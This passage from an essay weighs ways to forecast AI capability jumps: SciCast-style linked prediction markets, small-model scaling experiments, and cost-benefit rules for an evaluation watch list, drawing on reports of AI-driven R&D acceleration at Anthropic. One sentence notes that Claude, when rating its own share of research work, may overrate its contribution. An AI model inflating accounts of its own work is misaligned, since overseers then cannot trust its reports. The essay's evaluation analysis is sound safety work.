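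SciCast, which George Mason University ran for IARPA, came closer to a spillover network for capabilities. It was a prediction market, in which people spend points to change the group's probability and earn more points if they are right. Unusually, forecasters could also link questions. In an example from the university's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014), if forecasters raised their estimate of how many honeybee colonies would die that winter, the market automatically lowered its forecast of the cherry harvest.

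The same arithmetic would work for AI. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that AI systems will learn to write computer-checked proofs reliably. If that happens, they see a 60% chance that AI systems will find serious flaws in widely used software, and otherwise a 10% chance. The overall chance that AI systems will find such flaws is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. If progress on proofs raises the chance of reliable proof-writing to 50%, the chance of finding software flaws automatically rises to 35%. Each link in this network, unlike a citation share, is a judgement about how much one capability would change the chance of another.

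SciCast's scoring also rewarded early warnings of unlikely events. Someone who moved a probability from p to x received b × log(x/p) points if the event happened, where b is a constant (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*). With b at 100 and natural logarithms, moving a forecast from 2% to 20% earns 230 points if the event happens and loses 20 if it doesn't. The move gains points on average if the true chance is above about 8%.

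By January 2015, SciCast had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only around 200 forecasts a day, an average of one per question every four days. Small payments for taking part produced bursts of activity, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The team then began offering prizes for accuracy.

The evidence on accuracy doesn't settle whether the links helped. The university reported that its method had been about 40% better than a simple average of forecasts, but that result was for geopolitical questions. Laskey and colleagues later presented charts of SciCast's own accuracy, but measuring the value of the links would require running the same market without them. The programme that funded SciCast was also too short to score many long-range technology forecasts. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives its schedule as June 2013 to June 2015, and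 Wikipedia's *SciCast* reports that the market was on hiatus by January 2016, after losing its main IARPA funding.

A revived market could test a spillover network directly by letting a program that uses the network trade against human experts. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), which sets out the mathematics for markets like SciCast, points out that traders can be machines and can choose to bid only on cases they understand. If the program kept gaining points over several hundred questions, the network would probably contain information that the experts lacked. This test would not require reconstructing what people knew in 2022.

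### Small experiments as a rival

Researchers can also look for early signs directly, by training small models with a new method and extrapolating to large ones. Unlike a map of papers, these experiments measure whether the method works. The results often follow a scaling law such as

error = ε + A/p^a + B/d^b

where p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. The remaining constant, ε, is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model becomes.

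In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have given up on very small models too easily. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a promising method can look bad in a small test only because nobody tuned it properly.

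A university or a government institute could afford such a search without a company's help. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics chip, and training one billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 of these small runs.

Extrapolating much further is unreliable, because results from small models provide little information about the irreducible error. Suppose error falls from 3.0 to 2.5 when computing power rises 100-fold. An irreducible error of 1.5 or 2.0 would fit these results perfectly. If it is 1.5, the reducible part has fallen by a third, and another 10,000-fold increase would bring the total error to about 1.9. If it is 2.0, the reducible part has halved, and the same increase would bring the total only to about 2.1.

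Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old dispute over where to put normalisation layers, which keep a transformer's internal numbers in a stable range. The field took nearly three years to settle the dispute, and they reached the accepted answer using a handful of billion-parameter runs. But they already knew the answer, and one of their two extrapolation methods predicted that the rejected design would do better at larger scales.

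Forecasting a model's error is also not enough to forecast its capabilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier findings that two models with the same error have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. This does not hold when the training data differ. That is a serious gap, because much of Minerva's improvement on the MATH benchmark, the clearest spillover among the surprises, came from extra training on mathematical text.

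Small experiments and a network could still work well together. A network can rank millions of pairs of ideas with little computation but can't show which ones work, and no laboratory could run 256 variations of millions of experiments. Researchers could use the network to pick a few dozen methods that have recently entered a new area, then test each at several sizes. They would compare the results with those for a few dozen methods that specialists had picked without the network.

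### Private methods and AI-led research

Outsiders are losing access to the data a spillover network needs. Papers have always lagged behind the work they describe, and the leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually good idea of how much outsiders miss.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study for which METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main analysis estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable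 analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such information probably includes which methods work and where else they help, which is what a spillover network needs. Access would still leave some uncertainty, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers.

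Secrecy weakens the baselines too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. That view is hard to defend once the internal models are included. But companies usually publish a model's benchmark scores when they release it, while they may never publish its training methods, so secrecy probably weakens a spillover network more than it weakens trend extrapolation.

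Faster progress also makes old data less useful. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a 12-month-old map misses as much progress as a 23-month-old map used to.

AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. Claude may overrate its own contribution, but a consistent overestimate would not by itself explain such a steep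 rise.

AI agents could make old citation patterns a poor guide to future spillovers. The links in a spillover network are stable partly because people train in one field and read mostly within it. An AI agent can search the literature of every field for each task, so it might draw on distant fields more often. It could also use an idea without anyone citing the source.

AI-led research, however, could leave a much better record than citations do. A company can log which papers, programs and earlier results an agent opened before it solved a problem. If Anthropic recorded these sources for each of its 542 categories, it would have a detailed spillover network of its own research, with hardly any publication delay.

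Outsiders could benefit from a spillover network only through some kind of privileged access. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could build the network privately and publish only its warnings.

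### A watch list for early testing

The most defensible use of a spillover network is to produce a watch list, a short list of capabilities that evaluators should test for earlier or more often than usual. Evaluators can decide what to test with a simple rule. If acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L should the capability arrive, then acting is worthwhile when

probability > C / L

Suppose a test for one capability costs $200,000, and finding the capability early would let software companies fix flaws and avoid $20 million in damage. The test is worth running if the probability that the capability is there exceeds $200,000 / $20 million, or 1%. Delaying a product might cost $10 million and avoid the same damage, so its threshold is 50%. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairings, about one warning in seven (14%) was right, which is enough to justify the test but not the delay.

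L includes only the loss that acting would avoid. If the test detects the capability only 60% of the time, L falls to $12 million and the threshold rises to 1.7%. If the evaluators would have run the same test three months later anyway, L is only the damage that would occur in those three months.

Most evaluators can't afford every test that passes this rule, so they should start with the tests that avoid the most expected loss per dollar. These may not be the tests for the most likely capabilities. If two tests cost the same, a 2% chance of avoiding a $50 million loss is worth twice as much as a 10% chance of avoiding a $5 million loss.

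### False alarms and false reassurance

The same example shows when a network would change a decision. There, the network flagged 8 of the 10 pairings that led to a surprising gain, and 5% of the other 990. With a test that costs $200,000:

| Information available | Chance of a surprising gain | Avoidable loss that justifies a test |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives a warning | 14% | $1.4 million or more |
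| No network | 1% | $20 million or more |
| Network gives no warning | 0.2% | $94 million or more |

The network affects the decision to run the test only when the avoidable loss is between $1.4 million and $94 million. Below that range the test is never worthwhile, and above it evaluators should run the test whether or not the network gives a warning. A network that caught only 4 of the 10 surprises, with the same false-alarm rate, would affect the decision only between about $2.7 million and $32 million. No study has shown that a real network can perform as well as either of these.

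In this example, the false alarms would lead to about 50 unnecessary tests, at a cost of $10 million. Eight correct warnings would cover that cost if each avoided $20 million in losses, but not if each avoided only $1 million. False alarms also take up skilled staff's time and may lead people to ignore the list. Publishing the list could also show attackers which capabilities to look for.

False reassurance may be the bigger danger, because an organisation that trusts its warning system may stop looking elsewhere. Ordinary thresholds can create a similar problem. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.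 METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The rule about costs and losses can lead to a different decision in such a case. When the central estimate is just below a threshold, there can still be a substantial chance, perhaps one in three, that the true figure is above it. If the precautions are worthwhile at a probability of 10%, the company should take them without waiting for the central estimate to reach the threshold.

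Evaluators can guard against false reassurance by reserving some tests for capabilities the network didn't flag. Out of 100 tests a year, they might use the network to choose 40, ask experts to choose another 40, and draw the last 20 at random from everything else. The random tests would show roughly how much both lists miss. Evaluators could also compare every test score with the forecast recorded beforehand, and so learn something about the network's value each year, even without a dramatic surprise.
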